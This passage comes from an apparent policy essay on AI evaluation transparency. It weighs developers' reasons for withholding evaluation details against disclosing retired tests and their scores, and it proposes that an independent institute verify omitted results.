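Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details and limit access. McCaslin and colleagues accept that evaluation details can help people misuse a model or draw their attention to what it can do. The details may also reveal proprietary methods, and safety teams already work under severe time pressure. Charnock and colleagues note that giving outsiders more access could leak trade secrets, allow misuse of versions without safeguards and take up staff time to supervise evaluators, though they think developers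 can manage these risks with measures common in other industries.

None of this is a strong reason to withhold a dropped test's name, its last score or a dated explanation for dropping it. Listing every test run during training could be a burden, but listing only the tests from the previous card might take a few lines per release.

For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. The same could be done for omitted scores. An institute might confirm that a developer ran a retired test on release 4 and that the score was below 80 per cent, without publishing the number. This would show that release 4 had not crossed the threshold. It would work only if the institute could see the developer's test records, not just the results the developer chose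 to send.
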